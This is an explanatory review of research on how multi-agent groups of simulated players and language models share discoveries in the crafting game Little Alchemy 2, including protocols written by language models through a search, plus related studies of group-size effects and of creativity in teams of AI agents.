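Most of the agents are simulated players that use empowerment, but unlike those in the 2024 study, they have to estimate what a combination will produce. When an agent has borrowed items, it has a 50% chance of considering only combinations that use at least one of them. These agents therefore act on what others send them far more reliably than GPT-3.5 turbo did.

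### How a language model writes the protocols

Colas and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Flash write the protocols as short Python programs. The search began with five simple protocols, which also served as baselines for comparison:

- no sharing
- fixed pairs
- dynamic pairs, with visits
- a random network
- random sharing, in which each agent receives up to 20 random memories per step from the rest of the group

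For the first 50 rounds, the model wrote new protocols after reading these five. In each of the next 150 rounds, the search picked an existing protocol as a parent and showed it to the model with two protocols from outside its line of descent. The model had to improve the parent half the time and write a fundamentally different strategy the other half. If the program did not run, the model had up to three chances to fix it. The search then tested each working protocol in 30 simulated games and added it to the archive regardless of its average score.

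To choose a parent, the search drew a random number for each protocol from the distribution

Beta(1 + 3f, 1 + 3(1 − f))

and took the protocol with the highest draw. Here f is the protocol's score, rescaled so that the worst in the archive has 0 and the best has 1. Draws average 0.8 for the best protocol and 0.2 for the worst, so the search favours good protocols but sometimes returns to a weak one.

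The researchers ran the search five times. The best protocol from one run fills each agent's 20 places in two stages. It first gives up to 12 places to recipes for rare items, defined as those that at most two of the ten agents have, and skips any item the receiver already has or has already been sent. It starts at a different point in the list for each agent, so agents tend to receive different rare items. It then fills the remaining places with failed combinations whose ingredients the receiver has, so the receiver doesn't waste a turn trying them.

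### What the protocols achieved

Groups using the baselines discovered between 66 and 70 items on average. The best protocols from the five runs beat the best baseline by 33% on average, and the top one beat it by 37%. Their average lead was still 32% when the games continued to 300 steps, although the search had optimised for 150.

This comparison favours the new protocols, because each was selected by a long search and Colas and colleagues report no similar tuning of the baselines. Another test gives better evidence of the source of their advantage. The researchers took the 20 best and 20 worst protocols from each run and recorded who sent memories to whom, how many, and when. They replayed the same schedule in new games with randomly chosen memories. The average score of the 100 best protocols fell from 88 items to 67, about the level of no sharing, while the average for the 100 worst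 changed by less than one item.

A fixed schedule of contacts was therefore almost useless by itself. But the replay also made the schedule independent of what the agents currently knew. The original protocol might send a memory to an agent because that agent had just acquired the right ingredient, but the replay sent something to the same agent at the same step whether or not it had the ingredient. The test cannot separate the value of choosing the right memory from that of choosing the right recipient or moment.

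Colas and colleagues looked for more specific patterns in about 1,000 protocols that the model had written independently. The number of memories that agents received did not correlate with the score. The strongest predictor was a preference for recent discoveries, with a correlation of 0.64.

Sending failures to agents who hold both ingredients looks less useful in this larger set. The more a protocol did this, compared with random selection, the lower its score tended to be (a correlation of −0.54). The loan rule may explain this, since borrowing new items may help an agent more than a warning about a wasted turn. An agent told about a failed combination can borrow both ingredients if they are unfamiliar, but gains no new items to try if it already holds them.

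The five best protocols also did better than the baselines with groups for which the search had not optimised them:

| Agents | Average lead over the baselines |
|---|---|
| Six empowerment players | 17% |
| Twenty empowerment players | 49% |
| Random players | 18% |
| Language models | 16% |
| Mixed groups | 24% |

The lead may grow with group size because a larger group produces more memories while each agent can still receive only 20, so which ones it receives matters more. The 16% result for language models shows that the protocols do not depend on the simulated players' fixed rule for using borrowed items. Colas and colleagues name Gemini 3.0 Flash as the player, but the appendix labels the players' prompt with an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The prompt tells the model to list several combinations and predict their results before it chooses, which reverses the order used in the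 2024 study.

### What this means for the 2024 result

The most relevant result for the 2024 claim is that all five baselines scored between 66 and 70, so dynamic pairs can have gained at most four items over no sharing, fixed pairs or random sharing. The appendix adds five more networks, including a ring and a small-world network, and none came close to the best protocols. The baselines' individual scores appear only in a plot, and the paper's text gives no ranking for dynamic pairs when language models played.

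This makes it doubtful that dynamic connectivity helps much in Little Alchemy 2 generally, but it does not refute the 2024 result. The new study has no fully connected group with imposed copying. Random sharing is the nearest equivalent, but it lends different items to different agents, which may preserve some of the variety that full connection destroys. The scores and group sizes also differ.

Visits also differ in the 2026 version. Only one agent travels at a time, and each visit lasts 20 steps rather than 50, so a game has about seven complete visits among ten agents. Rerunning the 2024 groups and scoring them by the number of different items across the group would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

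Some of the evolved protocols resemble the older idea of letting subgroups diverge before they exchange discoveries. One protocol divides the agents into four groups named after the starting items. For the first 60% of the game, it reserves up to 16 of each agent's 20 places for memories from the agent's own group, and after that up to eight. The groups are never isolated, because at least four places are always open to memories from other groups, and more are open if the agent's own group has too few memories to fill its reserved places.

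Colas and colleagues also describe an "isolate-then-share dynamic" across the 1,000 protocols, but the evidence for it is weak. In the better protocols, agents' inventories tended to differ slightly less early in the game (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly more late in the game (0.12). Isolation followed by sharing should produce the opposite, with inventories diverging first and becoming more alike later. The design of individual protocols therefore supports the older idea better than these correlations do.

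All the protocols rely on a central program that can read every agent's inventory and memories. Colas and colleagues do not know whether equally good protocols exist when each member's knowledge is partly hidden. They hope to use similar protocols to help people work together, but they have not yet tested any with human groups, whose members might ignore what a program sends them.

### Evidence from other tasks

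Research on other tasks also suggests that the network is only one of several influences. In their review, Hemmatian and colleagues report that many messages between agents are redundant, so a system can drop them with little loss. They still favour moderately sparse networks, because in a dense one every error reaches every agent. In the map-search game, He and colleagues found that the type of agent mattered more than the network. Programs that used Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for deciding where to search next, earned more than the language models on the same maps and networks.

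Group size can also change what language models do together. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 otherwise. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and over many rounds the group usually settles on one word. The researchers measured how likely four models were to choose each word after every possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly.

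Larger groups were more predictable, but predictability did not rise in proportion to size. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of the runs that reached agreement. The share rose to 72% for groups of ten, 98% for groups of 100 and practically 100% for groups of 1,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Size could also reverse a preference. Individual Llama 3.1 agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

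These results are a reason not to assume that a finding from six agents will hold for 60. They do not show how connectivity affects a group, because any agent could meet any other in every simulation. Flint and colleagues leave other networks to future work. The results also do not show whether a larger crafting group would gain or lose from dynamic connectivity, because the word game rewards agreement, whereas a crafting group can benefit when its members do different things.

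*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to invention. Teams of three or six, either all people or all language models, each proposed one creative solution to a problem such as plastic waste or staff turnover. Five judges rated each idea's novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from. The researchers rescaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them. Language-model teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151.

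The teams' advantage over single models was smaller and depended on how the teams worked. GPT-4.1 scored 0.253 alone and 0.298 in its best team arrangement, but this comparison favours the team because it uses the best of several arrangements. When GPT-4.1 teams only generated and rated ideas, without discussing them, they averaged 0.212, less than the model scored alone. Teams of six did no better than teams of three.

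Hu and colleagues did not compare communication networks. Their closest test used teams that held no discussion, in which agents either saw the ideas others had already proposed or worked separately. Teams that saw earlier ideas scored 0.033 higher, mainly because their ideas were more novel. This may not count against separating agents, because the prompt also told agents who saw earlier ideas to propose something different. That instruction may have produced the gain, much as telling agents to start at random helped in the map-search game. The task also has no long chain of discoveries in which early copying could close off a path.

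The form of discussion mattered much less for a model that reasons at length before answering. Average scores varied by 0.096 between discussion formats for GPT-4.1, but by 0.023 for OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting. Hu and colleagues suggest that internal reasoning already gives such models some of the benefit that others get from discussion. If the same is true in Little Alchemy 2, connectivity may matter less for current models than it did for GPT-3.5 turbo, but neither crafting study makes this comparison.
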